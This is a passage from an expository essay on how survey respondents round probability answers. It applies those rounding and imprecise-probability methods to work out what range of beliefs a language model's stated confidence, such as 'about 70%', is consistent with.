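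### The tail-and-centre algorithm

Giustinelli and colleagues used these findings to design an algorithm that first assigns each person a rounding type and then uses that type to put a range around each of their answers.

The algorithm groups a person's answers by domain (health, finances, the economy) and by whether they fall in the tails of the scale (0 to 24 and 76 to 100) or the centre (25 to 75). Within each domain, a person's grain, or degree of rounding, may therefore differ between the tails and the centre.

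To find the centre grain, the algorithm first assigns each centre answer the coarsest grain that could have produced it. A 62 is assigned 1, a 45 is assigned 5, a 60 is assigned 10, a 75 is assigned 25, and a 50 is assigned 50. The algorithm then tries the grains from finest to coarsest and assigns the person the first one that fits. A grain fits if at least two centre answers in the domain are that fine or finer, or if one is and so is a centre answer in another domain. The tails work the same way, with grains of 1, 5, 10 and 100, except that the supporting answer from another domain may come from anywhere on the scale. The resulting type is an upper limit on how coarsely the person rounds, so somebody of type 10 rounds to the nearest ten "or to a finer degree".

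The paper's own example is a respondent who answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. Both tail answers, 5 and 85, are multiples of five but not of ten, so the tail grain is 5. Both centre answers, 30 and 60, are multiples of ten, so the centre grain is 10. Each answer gets a range as wide as its grain, with the answer in the middle:

5 → [2.5, 7.5]  
30 → [25, 35]  
60 → [55, 65]  
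85 → [82.5, 87.5]

Under the 2010 rule, the 5 and the 85 would have counted as proof that this person rounds to multiples of 5 across the whole scale, so the range would have been [27.5, 32.5] for the 30 and [57.5, 62.5] for the 60. Under the new rule, more finely rounded answers in the tails no longer narrow the ranges in the centre.

The uncertainty in these ranges carries over into later calculations. The four answers average 45, but the four beliefs could average anywhere from 41.25, if each is at the bottom of its range, to 48.75, if each is at the top. The algorithm makes no assumption about where in its range a belief lies.

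A fifth answer, say 45, can change the result. If the person has also used a multiple of five, or something finer, in the centre for another domain, the centre grain drops to 5 and the 30 becomes [27.5, 32.5]. Otherwise the grain stays at 10, and even the 45 gets a 10-point range, [40, 50]. If the fifth answer is instead 2, and no other domain contains anything as fine, the tail grain stays at 5 and the 2 becomes [0, 4.5], cut off at zero. This range looks odd, because nobody rounding to the nearest five would say 2. If a sixth answer is 98, the tails contain two numbers that aren't multiples of five, so the tail grain becomes 1 and the algorithm takes all the tail answers at face value, including the 5 and the 85.

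Ranges can overlap where the tails meet the centre. For example, the range for an answer of 24 with a tail grain of 5 ends at 26.5, but the range for an answer of 30 with a centre grain of 10 starts at 25. The algorithm then trims the centre range, so the range for 30 becomes [26.5, 35].

### How coarse people turn out to be

Giustinelli and colleagues applied the algorithm to about 28,000 people. The shares below are sums of the types they list. In each group of rows, the remaining people gave only the coarsest answers or too few answers to classify.

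| | Health | Finances | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre grain 5 or finer | 6.3% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Centre grain 10 | 52.2% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| Centre grain 25 or 50 | 29.1% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| Tail grain 5 or finer | 36.8% | 54.5% | 34.2% |
| Tail grain 10 | 46.1% | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| Finer in the tails than in the centre | 45.4% | 61.0% | 40.4% |
| Same in both | 32.6% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Coarser in the tails | 6.7% | 2.9% | 5.9% |

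An answer of 70 is in the centre of the scale, where fewer than one person in twelve has shown that they round to the nearest 5 or more finely. The algorithm therefore turns most people's 70 into the range [65, 75]. It often gives a 90 from the same person a range half as wide.

The differences between domains are harder to interpret. People answered about three times as many questions on finances as on health or the economy, so they had more chances to give the two fine answers that the rule requires. That could explain some of the gap between 61% and 40%. The comparison of tails and centre has a similar problem, because on many questions more of the informative answers fall in the tails, and the rule for tails accepts supporting evidence from the whole scale. The difference in the raw answers about living to 75 suggests that people really do round more finely in the tails, but the share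 who do so is probably less certain than two decimal places imply.

In the 2014 wave, about 7% of responses to the question about living to 75 were treated as exact, 28% were assigned a range 5 points wide, 43% a range of 10 points, and 15% a range of 25 points or more. For the chance that mutual funds would rise within a year, about a tenth of responses were assigned the full range from 0 to 100, nearly all of them from people who hadn't given a number.

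People with more education or better cognitive scores give finer answers in every domain, both in the tails and in the centre of the scale, but the differences are modest. Among white women in their fifties with a bachelor's degree, the model predicts that 3.1% of those with a cognitive score one standard deviation below average use only 0, 50 and 100 when answering about health, compared with 1.5% of those one standard deviation above. The predicted share who round to multiples of 5 in the tails and multiples of 10 in the centre rises from 18.5% to 22.0%. People over 80 round more coarsely than people in their fifties with the same cognitive scores, but there is no simple pattern at the ages in between. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that such findings could help researchers whose surveys contain too few questions to run the algorithm. Because the effects are modest, however, a person's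 age and education are a poor substitute for their other answers.

### Too wide is safe, too narrow is wrong

The algorithm can give a respondent a range that is too wide or one that is too narrow, and the second error is worse. Suppose a woman rounds to the nearest five and says 70, so her belief lies between 67.5 and 72.5. If the algorithm gives her [65, 75], the range still contains her belief. Any conclusion that holds for every value in that range also holds for her belief, so the researcher's result is only vaguer than necessary. Now suppose she says 70 because she rounds to the nearest ten, and her belief is 66. If the algorithm gives her [67.5, 72.5], the range excludes her belief, and a conclusion drawn from it may be false without the researcher being able to tell from the data.

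That is why the algorithm requires two fine answers. When the evidence is unclear, it keeps people in the coarser type. But the ranges can also be too wide to be useful, since a range of [0, 100] around every answer would never be wrong and would tell the researcher nothing.

The algorithm can make ranges too narrow in two ways. If someone's answers look coarser in the tails than in the centre, it applies the centre's finer grain to the tails. It also treats answers with a grain of 1 as exact, although a person who rounds to whole numbers could say 70 when their belief is 70.4.

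A bigger risk is that people may not round every answer in a domain to the same degree. A man may know quite precisely how likely he is to keep his job but have only a vague idea whether he will leave an inheritance. The algorithm treats both as personal finances, so two precise answers about work will narrow the range around his answer about the inheritance. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) provides some evidence that people round more coarsely than the usual ranges allow. Gouret used the question format of another survey, the Survey of Economic Expectations, to measure rounding separately for each question. A substantial fraction of the answers were grossly rounded, including a majority of the 50s and many of the other multiples of ten. If the same is true in the Health and Retirement Study, [65, 75] is too narrow for some of the people who say 70.

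In the journal version, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari validated the approach with answers from the 2016 wave, two years after the last wave in their original analysis. New answers are a good test of whether people keep their rounding habits, but they can't establish that a belief lay inside its range, because the survey records only what people say. Manski and Molinari had already proposed asking people directly how much they round and why, and a 2016 dementia module in the study included such follow-up questions.

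The reasons for rounding matter because the algorithm assumes an exact belief behind each answer, while people may instead round because they have only a rough idea. Giustinelli and colleagues point out that the algorithm's range is still correct if it contains everything the person considers plausible. The range [65, 75] would be too narrow for a man who feels that his chances are "somewhere between 60 and 80" and says 70.

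### What stronger assumptions buy

Even if every range is correct, the results can be discouraging. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the stated chance of living to 75 changes with age, and fits a straight line. If v is a person's belief and x is the person's age minus the average age, the slope of the line is Σxv / Σx². With ranges in place of exact beliefs, the slope can be anything between

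Σ min(x·v_L, x·v_U) / Σx² and Σ max(x·v_L, x·v_U) / Σx²

where v_L and v_U are the ends of each person's range. (Ying gives the general form, for several explanatory variables.) Say that half the sample is ten years older than average and half is ten years younger, and that every range is 10 points wide. If the answers taken at face value give a slope of 0.3 percentage points per year, the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.8. The researcher can't even tell whether the expectation rises or falls with age. A larger sample would not help.

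The extremes require strange patterns of belief. To get −0.2, for example, every older person's belief must be at the bottom of their range and every younger person's at the top. Most researchers would call that implausible, and an assumption from the statistical literature on coarse data makes such patterns easier to dismiss.

An analyst of coarse data sees a set, such as an income bracket, and knows that the true value lies somewhere in it. "Coarsening at random" means that the probability of observing a given set is the same whichever of its members is the true value. Suppose a very coarse answer of 50 stands for anything between 25 and 75. The assumption requires a person with a belief of 30 to be exactly as likely to answer that coarsely as a person with a belief of 50. If it holds, the analyst can ignore how the coarsening came about and use the report only as evidence that the true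 value lies in the set. The assumption plays the same role as assuming that people who skip a survey question resemble those who answer it.

Giustinelli and colleagues do not make this assumption when they analyze the Health and Retirement Study. Respondents report single numbers, so the researcher has to construct the sets before asking whether the rounding is random. Rounding also differs from person to person. The assumption could easily fail. If people with a belief of 30 answer exactly more often than people with a belief of 50, then a coarse answer carries information about where in the set the belief lies.

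Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, went the other way and modelled the whole process by which a person arrives at an answer. They studied four questions from the same survey, which people had answered up to seven times over twelve years. In their model each person has an exact belief, y, which depends on characteristics such as education, on a lasting personal component and on chance. The person then either declines to answer, says 50 to express complete uncertainty, or reports y rounded to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. How coarsely people round also depends on their characteristics, on a lasting personal tendency and on chance. For a given person, the probability of a 70 is

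P(70) = P(reports y) · [r₁ · P(69.5 < y < 70.5) + r₅ · P(67.5 < y < 72.5) + r₁₀ · P(65 < y < 75)]

where r₁, r₅ and r₁₀ are the probabilities of rounding to the nearest 1, 5 and 10. Rounding to 25 or 50 drops out because it can't produce a 70. The model finds the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, and the heaps are what pin down the rounding: the taller the peak at 70 compared with 69 and 65, the more people must round to tens.

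Such a model gives probabilities, whereas the tail-and-centre algorithm gives only a range. If someone rounds to the nearest 1 in 5% of cases, to the nearest 5 in 25% and to the nearest 10 in 60%, and beliefs around 70 are evenly spread, the three terms in the brackets are in the ratio 0.05 to 1.25 to 6. There is then an 82% probability that a stated 70 came from rounding to the nearest 10, and a 59% probability that the belief lies between 67.5 and 72.5. For a person whose centre grain is 10, the algorithm would give [65, 75].

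Kleinjans and van Soest make many assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions for both the chance components and the lasting ones, and a fixed order of coarseness in rounding that runs from 1 to 50. These assumptions let them estimate single values for the quantities of interest. They observe that Manski and Molinari, who assumed very little about rounding, got large, uninformative ranges for average beliefs. In Kleinjans and van Soest's model, almost all the answers of 50 on three of the four questions are ordinary rounding, and few express complete uncertainty. They also find that ignoring rounding and non-answers leads researchers to overestimate how much social background affects the expected chance of leaving or receiving an inheritance, although most other estimates hardly change.

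Under both approaches, people's tendencies to round persist over time. If the distributions in the structural model are wrong, its exact-looking estimates will be wrong too, whereas the algorithm's ranges don't depend on them. The structural model is probably more useful for making a best guess about a large group, because it gives some weight to what is plausible. The ranges are safer for working out what a particular answer of 70 rules out. Both approaches require many answers from the same respondent. The Health and Retirement Study took twelve years to collect a hundred from each person, but a language model can produce thousands in an afternoon.

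## What range of beliefs is consistent with "about 70%"?

The survey algorithm works out how a person rounds and then puts a range around each answer. We can't assume that a language model rounds at all, so we first have to consider how its reports might relate to its beliefs. We'll assume for now that the model's underlying belief is a single number, b, and call the number it writes r(b). The consistent range for a report of 70 contains every b for which r(b) = 70 under at least one reporting rule that is still possible given what we know. The table starts with the strongest assumption and ends with none.

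| Assumption about the reporting rule | Belief behind a report of 70 |
|---|---|
| The model writes its exact belief | 70 |
| It rounds to the nearest 1, or more finely | 69.5 to 70.5 |
| It rounds to the nearest 5, or more finely | 67.5 to 72.5 |
| It rounds to the nearest 10, or more finely | 65 to 75 |
| It picks the nearest value from its own menu | 65 to 75, if the neighboring values are 60 and 80 |
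| It reports beliefs that are on the menu exactly, and a higher belief never gives a lower report | 60 to 80, with the same neighbors |
| A higher belief never gives a lower report | A band of percentiles, with no fixed numbers |
| No assumption | 0 to 100 |

As in the survey algorithm, each grain is only an upper limit, so the range from 65 to 75 also covers a model that sometimes rounds to fives and sometimes to tens. The table leaves out grains of 20, 25 and 50 because they can't produce a 70.

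*Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, by the linguist Krifka, gives a reason to consider rounding to tens and fives rather than threes or sevens. Krifka argues that speakers choose among scales of different coarseness and report the nearest point on the chosen scale, so that anything from 35 to 45 becomes 40 on a scale of tens. The simplest way to refine a scale is to halve its steps, which turns tens into fives. A scale of threes would be odd because its points don't have short names. Krifka is writing about people, but models may have learned the same scales.

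### The menu rule

Since models' reports don't follow a regular grid, we can replace the grid with the menu of values that the model actually writes. If it always picks the nearest one, the bounds are the midpoints between neighboring values. For menu values m₁ < m₂ < … < m_k, a report of m_i means

(m_(i−1) + m_i) / 2 ≤ b ≤ (m_i + m_(i+1)) / 2

with 0 as the lower bound for the smallest value and 100 as the upper bound for the largest.

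Suppose a model rounds its belief to the nearest of 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 and 100%. A report of 70% then means a belief between 65% and 75%. A report of 90% means a belief between 85% and 92.5%, so the stated number isn't in the middle of its range. A report of 95% covers 92.5% to 97.5%, and a report of 100% covers 97.5% to 100%. A report of 60% covers everything from 0 to 65%, because the model has no lower option.

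The range depends on which other values the model might have reported, and that can be hard to determine. When Dai and Wang put 1,000 knowledge questions to GPT-5.2, it used 23 different confidence values, but three of them made up 83.2% of the reports. The other 20 averaged about eight reports each. Suppose a model mostly writes 65, 70 and 75 and occasionally writes 72. The highest belief consistent with a report of 70 is 71 if 72 counts as one of the model's options, and 72.5 if it doesn't.

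How often the model states a value helps show whether that value belongs on the menu. If 72 is on the menu, the nearest-value rule would produce it for every belief from 71 to 73.5, an interval of 2.5 points, and would produce 70 for the 3.5 points from 67.5 to 71. If beliefs are spread fairly evenly over this region, there should be about seven 72s for every ten 70s. If there is only one 72 for every fifty 70s, the model usually doesn't state 72 even when it is the nearest value, and 72 should come off the menu. Leaving out a rare value is the safer mistake because it only makes the range wider.

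### When the model doesn't pick the nearest value

A model might round down instead of to the nearest ten, or write 70 for anything that seems higher than 60 but not quite 80. Suppose only that it writes 60 when its belief is 60 and 80 when its belief is 80, and that a higher belief never gives a lower report. A belief below 60 can't produce a 70, because a belief of 60 produces only a 60, and a belief above 80 can't either, because a belief of 80 already produces an 80. The belief must therefore lie between 60 and 80, a range twice as wide as rounding to the nearest ten would give.

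We can also drop the assumption that the model ever reports its belief exactly, and assume only that a higher belief never leads to a lower report. A belief of 97 could then be reported as 70. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 300 have reports below 70, 150 have reports of exactly 70 and 550 have reports above 70. The beliefs behind the 300 lower reports can't be higher than any belief reported as 70, and those behind the 550 higher reports can't be lower. Each belief reported as 70 therefore lies between the 30th and 45th percentiles of the model's beliefs on those questions.

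In general,

share of reports below 70 ≤ percentile of the belief ≤ share of reports at or below 70

Converting percentiles into probabilities requires knowing how the model's beliefs are distributed, which can't be determined from the reports. If the beliefs are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the 30th and 45th percentiles are 65% and 72.5%. If they are spread evenly from 80% to 100%, those percentiles are 86% and 89%, and a report of 70% is far too low. The model could produce the same reports in both cases.

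Each reported value covers a range of belief percentiles as wide as that value's share of all reports. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro put 68.4% of its reports at 100, so a 100 from Gemini could stand for any belief in the top 68.4% of its beliefs on those questions. A value that makes up 2% of reports would place a belief within a range of 2 percentile points. Rare values therefore reveal more about a belief's rank than common ones, though not necessarily more about the probability itself.

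All of this assumes that the same belief always produces the same report. When the software samples at a temperature above zero, the same belief can come out as 60 in one reply and 80 in the next, so a higher report no longer guarantees a higher belief. Asking each question many times and using the median report would partly correct for this.

### Finding the grain in a model's record

We can only tell which row of the table applies to a particular model from a record of its other answers, as with people. A report of 70 falls in what Giustinelli and colleagues call the centre of the scale, so reports of 95 and 98 are weak evidence of how finely it is rounded. The record needs many reports in the centre, which easy quiz questions rarely produce.

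Their rule for choosing a grain doesn't transfer to models as it stands. It assigns a person the finest grain that at least two answers support, which is cautious when a person has given a few dozen answers, but a model can give thousands. Suppose that one in 200 of a model's answers in the centre is a number such as 63 and the rest are multiples of five. The chance of finding two or more answers that aren't multiples of five is about 3% in a record of 50 such answers and about 96% in a record of 1,000. With two or more, the algorithm would take every 70 from this model at face value, even though the model is the same in both cases. A longer record should give a better estimate of the grain, but under the two-answer rule it makes the ranges too narrow.

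The relative heights of neighboring heaps are a better guide. Take another constructed record, with 45 reports of 60, 15 of 65 and 45 of 70. If the model always rounded to the nearest five, and its beliefs were spread evenly over this region, 65 would be as common as its neighbors. If it always rounded to the nearest ten, 65 would never appear. Let q be the share of answers that it rounds to the nearest five, with the rest rounded to the nearest ten. A report of 65 then comes from 5 points of belief in a share q of cases. A report of 70 comes from 5 points in a share q of cases and from 10 points in the rest. So

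reports of 65 / reports of 70 = 5q / (5q + 10(1 − q)) = q / (2 − q)

The ratio in this record is 1/3, so q is one half. Of the 45 reports of 70, 15 came from rounding to fives and 30 from rounding to tens.

For a model, it is safer to assume the coarsest rounding it regularly uses, which here gives a range of 65 to 75. Because the model also gives some 65s, the two-answer rule would assign every 70 the range from 67.5 to 72.5. That range would be wrong for 15 of the 45 reports, or a third, because half of the 30 beliefs that the model rounded to tens lie outside it.

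A report of 65 from the same model implies a narrower range than a report of 70, because rounding to tens can't produce 65. The model's belief is then between 62.5 and 67.5. Two numbers from one model in reply to the same prompt can therefore differ in precision by a factor of two.

Giustinelli and colleagues note that researchers can change where the tails begin or divide the scale into more parts, such as outer tails, inner tails and a centre. This would be useful for models, whose reports cluster in the top few points of the scale. A model that distinguishes 95, 98 and 99 may still report only multiples of ten around 70.

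### Matching the prompt, scale and subject

A model's past reports can show how coarsely it rounded a new one only if it used the same reporting rule for both, and small changes can alter that rule. Even the subject of the questions seems to matter. GPT-5.2 used 23 distinct values on Dai and Wang's knowledge questions, 19 on school maths and 20 on common misconceptions. Llama 4 Maverick used 30, 24 and 26 on the same three sets. Both models used the fewest values on the maths set, even though it had the most questions, so the number of questions doesn't explain the difference.

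The scale matters more. For GPT-5.2, even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced the share of answers that were multiples of five from 94.2% to 89.1%. A record collected on a scale from 0 to 20 would be a still poorer match for statements made in percentages.

The wording of a prompt can limit the kinds of answer a model gives. Dai and Wang required a whole number in a fixed format. In pilot runs without this requirement, about 8% of replies contained a range such as "85–90" or a number that wasn't whole. Answers collected under their prompt contain no ranges and no "about", so they are an imperfect guide to how the same model would answer in an ordinary chat. Dai and Wang also tried telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, and its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. But a model can separate them equally well while using a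 different set of numbers, so this result doesn't justify pooling answers from different prompts.

The best comparison for a forecast of "about 70%" would be a few hundred other forecasts on similar questions, from the same version of the model, with the same prompt and temperature. A researcher who controls the prompt can easily collect such a record. Someone who reads a screenshot of a chat may not know the prompt, the settings or even the version, so they can't be sure which record would match.

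### Is a model one respondent?

In a survey, all the answers in a record come from one person. It's less obvious what the equivalent of that person is when a model answers.

A fixed model with a fixed prompt is in some ways a better survey respondent than a person. It doesn't get tired or grow older between surveys, it's easy to ask it the same question again, and each question can start a new conversation, so it needn't remember its earlier answers. But a model has learned to write like many different people. One question may elicit the style of a statistician who writes 63%, and another the style of a commentator who writes "about 70%". The answer also depends on the reasoning before it. A model that multiplies odds step by step may write 19%, while the same model might write 20% if it answered at once. A record that mixes these two kinds of answer would describe neither well.

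The method requires a reporting rule that stays the same across the answers in the record. Researchers can check this by splitting the record by subject, question length or the presence of calculations, and comparing how often 65 appears relative to 60 and 70 in each part. If the ratios are similar, it is reasonable to treat the model and prompt as one respondent. If they differ, researchers need to estimate the grain separately for each part. Splitting the record randomly in half gives a benchmark for how much the ratios vary by chance.

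So a single respondent is at best a particular combination of model version, prompt, scale and settings, and sometimes that combination on only one subject. Giustinelli and colleagues similarly allow the same person to round to different degrees on health and finances.

### What "about" adds

All the ranges so far would be the same if the model had written "70%" without "about". On Krifka's account, the extra word shouldn't make much difference, because round numbers tend to sound approximate anyway. Krifka's example is a Swiss road sign announcing a stop sign in 103 metres, which visitors find ridiculously precise, though nobody would notice a sign that said 100 metres.

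This happens because hearers consider what else the speaker could have said. They take "thirty-eight" to mean exactly 38, because a speaker who needed only a rough figure could have used the shorter "forty". "Forty" itself can be rough or exact. The rough reading covers several values around 40 and the exact reading covers only one, so the rough reading is more probable unless the context calls for precision, as in an arithmetic lesson.

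A report of 70% covers 10 points of belief if the system rounds to tens, and 5 points if it rounds to fives. If the two scales are considered equally likely beforehand, and so are all beliefs in the region, a report of 70% is twice as likely to have come from rounding to tens as from rounding to fives. The constructed record above has the same ratio, with 30 of the 45 reports of 70% coming from rounding to tens.

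Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, tested whether people read round numbers this way in a series of experiments with American English speakers. In the first, 420 people judged whether a statement such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" was a reasonable description when the true number was slightly different. They were more tolerant of round numbers than of numbers such as 32, as Krifka would expect.

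In the next experiment, 236 people read similar statements and judged what the speaker had said. When the speaker said "about 30", they accepted "27–33" as a paraphrase in 86% of trials. When the speaker said just "30", they accepted it in only 10%, barely more than the 6% for "exactly 30". These figures combine round and other numbers, which followed the same pattern. People might have rejected the range because they had a different one in mind, or because the practice trials had taught them to reject ranges, so Katzir and Ariel removed the practice trials and replaced the range with "close to 30". People then accepted the paraphrase in 87% of trials with "about", 37% with the number alone and 21% with "exactly". Again, they didn't seem to read round numbers more loosely than others.

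People thus allow speakers to round, but they don't assume that a speaker has rounded. These experiments were about counting objects, and people may well be more flexible about probabilities, which can't be counted. Some earlier studies found that readers do take bare round numbers as approximate, and that adding a hedge changes nothing. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the newer results suggest that many readers will take a plain "70%" to mean exactly 70%, which is the strongest assumption in the table, whereas "about" marks the number as approximate.

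The consistent range depends on how the model writes, not on how people read. If the model uses "about" as people do, the word makes the first row of the table implausible but doesn't show which of the other rows is right. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that the lack of a fixed width is an advantage, because "around" can convey what a speaker knows better than an interval with sharp ends. Suppose a reader thinks that "about 70" allows a deviation of up to 2, 5 or 10 points, with each limit equally likely. A belief of 71 fits all three limits, a belief of 74 fits two, and a belief of 78 fits only one. If the reader considered these beliefs equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, whereas "between 60 and 80" would have left them equally likely.

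"About 70%" can therefore indicate which beliefs are more likely, which a range alone doesn't. To turn it into strict bounds, a reader has to choose the largest deviation that "about" allows, since the word doesn't specify one.

A model may also write "about" out of habit. A record of its free-form answers can test this. If the model writes "about 70%" but plain "73%", the word probably marks rounding. If it puts "about" in front of nearly every probability, including 73%, the word doesn't show how coarsely any particular one is rounded. Dai and Wang's data can't test this because their answer format didn't allow the word.

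### When 70 is a default

The most serious problem for all these ranges is that the model may write the same number whatever it believes. Dai and Wang suggest something like this when they describe each model's most common value as a "default token-level output". Their evidence is that accuracy falls short of the stated confidence. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on 85% of the answers to which it assigned 95%. But an overconfident model that reported its beliefs perfectly would show the same gap.

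A more direct test compares the answers that received the commonest value with all the others. If the model writes 100 regardless of its belief, the answers marked 100 should be no more accurate than the rest. The published figures allow a rough version of this test:

| Model and commonest value | Questions | Accuracy at that value | Accuracy of all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 95 | Knowledge | 89% | 82% |
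| GPT-5.2, 95 | School maths | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, 95 | Misconceptions | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 | Knowledge | 83% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 | School maths | 79% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 | Misconceptions | 75% | 58% |

The last column follows from the overall accuracy and the share of answers at the most common value. Some of the accuracies in this paper look odd, so the exact differences deserve little weight. But if they are roughly right, neither model gives its most common value entirely at random. Gemini's 100 on knowledge questions comes closest to a pure default, with a difference of only 3 points, but this could also be because Gemini's beliefs on those questions have little to do with whether it is right.

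Accuracy at neighboring values can help show whether "70%" is a rounded belief. Suppose a model's answers marked 60% are right 55% of the time and those marked 80% are right 75% of the time. If 70% is a rounded belief, and higher beliefs go with higher accuracy, the accuracy of answers marked 70% should fall between those two figures. If they are right 88% of the time, close to the model's average on all questions, they probably include many answers about which the model was much more confident. How often the model says 70% is another clue, because rounding to the nearest ten gathers only beliefs between 65% and 75%. If 70% appears five times as often as 60% or 80%, either the model's beliefs are unusually concentrated in that range or it is using 70% as a default.

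If a model uses 70 as a default, the range of beliefs consistent with a report of 70 depends on when it uses that default. A model might write 70 whenever it is neither clearly confident nor clearly doubtful. A higher belief would still never produce a lower report, so the percentile bound would hold. If 25% of reports are below 70 and 40% are at 70, a belief reported as 70 lies somewhere between the 25th and 65th percentiles of the model's beliefs. But if the model sometimes writes 70 whatever it believes, a higher belief can produce a lower report, and a single report of 70 is consistent with any belief from 0 to 100.

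We can still say something about a group of reports if we can limit the share of defaults. Suppose that at most a share d of the 70s are defaults and the rest are beliefs rounded to the nearest ten. Then at least 1 − d of the beliefs lie between 65 and 75, and the average belief behind the 70s satisfies

65(1 − d) ≤ average belief ≤ 75(1 − d) + 100d

The average belief behind the 70s is lowest if every default belief is 0 and highest if every one is 100. With no defaults, the average lies between 65 and 75. If a tenth of the 70s are defaults, it lies between 58.5 and 77.5. In a hypothetical record, 40% of all reports are 70, and the neighboring heaps suggest that rounding alone would produce 8%. Four fifths of the 70s would then be defaults, and the average could be anywhere from 13 to 95. Rounding to tens instead of fives widens the range by only 5 points, while a default share of one in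 ten widens it by 9.

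## What if there is no single number behind the answer?

The ranges worked out so far assume that the model has one exact belief and rounds it when reporting it. But its belief may instead be a range of probabilities, which is called an imprecise probability. Suppose there are two bags of 100 balls, one with 68 red balls and the other with somewhere between 60 and 80. A person who knows only this could put the chance of drawing a red ball at "about 70%" for either bag. For the first bag, the person is rounding a precise belief and could give the missing digit if asked. For the second, the person's belief is imprecise, so any further digit would be made up.

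We can tell the two apart by how people bet. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the ball is red. With the first bag, a sensible person buys the ticket at any price below 68 cents and sells it at any price above that. With the second, a cautious person buys at 60 cents or less, sells at 80 cents or more, and does neither at prices in between.

An imprecise belief also changes what a report rules out. If the belief is a range from l to u, and the person rounds its midpoint to the nearest ten, a report of 70 no longer puts the whole belief between 65 and 75. It implies only that

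65 ≤ (l + u) / 2 ≤ 75

The range from 60 to 80 fits, but so do 45 to 90 and even 30 to 100. The person may not use the midpoint, in which case still more ranges fit.

### Why people round

In 2010, Manski and Molinari proposed two motives for rounding, which Giustinelli and colleagues summarize as simplifying communication and conveying partial knowledge. Someone with the first motive has a precise probability in mind and rounds it when answering, while someone with the second has no precise probability to round. A person's record of answers can show how coarsely they round, but not which motive they have.

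Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked people why they had rounded. They used a monthly survey of German households by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. In July 2024, participants divided 100 percentage points among possible ranges for the coming year's inflation, and 92% used only multiples of five. Dovern and Glas then asked those who had used at least one multiple of five for their main reason for doing so, and 2,174 households answered. Of these, 41% said the rounded numbers reflected their actual expectations, 24% said they had wanted to simplify their answer, and 14% said they had been uncertain about it. Most of the others said they wanted to save time, would rather not have answered, or weren't familiar with inflation or probability.

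If we take the replies literally, few people round because they are unsure. But the most common reply, "My actual expectations", could come from someone whose belief is exactly 20% or from someone who has never thought about it more finely than "about a fifth".

Dovern and Glas also measured how widely each household spread its points over the possible inflation rates. Households that rounded more tended to have wider spreads, but those that gave uncertainty as their reason for rounding had practically the same average spread as the others. Dovern and Glas therefore warn against using rounding as a measure of uncertainty, though they add that people may not know why they rounded and cite a laboratory experiment in which uncertainty did cause rounding. A forecast can also be spread out without reflecting imprecise beliefs. Someone who puts 50% on each of two inflation rates may hold both probabilities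 precisely, as most people do for a fair coin.

### Asking people for a number or a range

The 2016 dementia module of the Health and Retirement Study separated precise from imprecise beliefs more directly. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, who describe the module in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), designed it for 1,293 eligible participants, none of whom had a dementia diagnosis or lived in a nursing home. The interviewer asked for the percent chance that the person would ever develop dementia, and then whether the answer was exact or the person was "rounding or approximating". People who said they had rounded could then give either an unrounded number or, if they were uncertain about the chances, a range.

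The economists could use the answers of 1,255 people:

| First answer | People | Exact | Rounded, then a number | Range | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 233 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| Anything else | 816 | 27.1% | 13.2% | 53.9% | 5.8% |
| All | 1,255 | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

Nearly half of these people had an imprecise probability. Most of them first gave a number and then a range, while 6.5% of all respondents gave a range straight away. The median range was 20 points wide, and the widest tenth of ranges spanned 80 points or more. About as many people had imprecise probabilities of entering a nursing home or buying long-term care insurance. When the interviewer asked them to suppose they certainly would, or certainly wouldn't, develop dementia, only 17% to 27% still had imprecise probabilities for these events. That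 fits the partial-knowledge motive, since ranges became rarer when people could treat one unknown as settled.

Of the 442 people who gave a number first and a range second, 31% gave a range that didn't contain their number. For 15%, the number was more than 10 points outside the range. Only 11% had started with the midpoint of the range they later gave.

The people who rounded but then gave a precise number also tended to move their answers away from 50%. On average, the 46 people who settled on 20% had first said 25%, and the 12 who settled on 80% had first said 62%. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the true belief and conclude that people at first over-report small probabilities and under-report large ones.

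Ordinary rounding can't explain this, because a person who believes 80% and rounds to the nearest ten says 80. If first answers are drawn towards the centre of the scale, the belief will tend to lie further out than the report, and a range with the report in the middle will be in the wrong place. Suppose, for illustration, that people move their belief b two fifths of the way towards 50 before they round to the nearest ten:

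report = 50 + 0.6 · (b − 50), rounded to the nearest ten

A report of 70 then comes from beliefs between 75 and about 92, so the symmetric range from 65 to 75 misses nearly all of them. The percentile bound still holds, because a higher belief never produces a lower report.

The second answers may not deserve so much trust, however. To show what a range could look like, the interviewers gave three examples: "less than 20 percent," "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent." According to the published counts, 193 of the 442 people then gave one of these three ranges. Of all the 10- and 20-point ranges people gave, only these three didn't contain the average first answer of the people who chose them. The examples also seem to have influenced the people who gave a single number the second time. The share of them who said 20, 30, 40 or 80 rose from 24% on the first try to 59% on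 the second.

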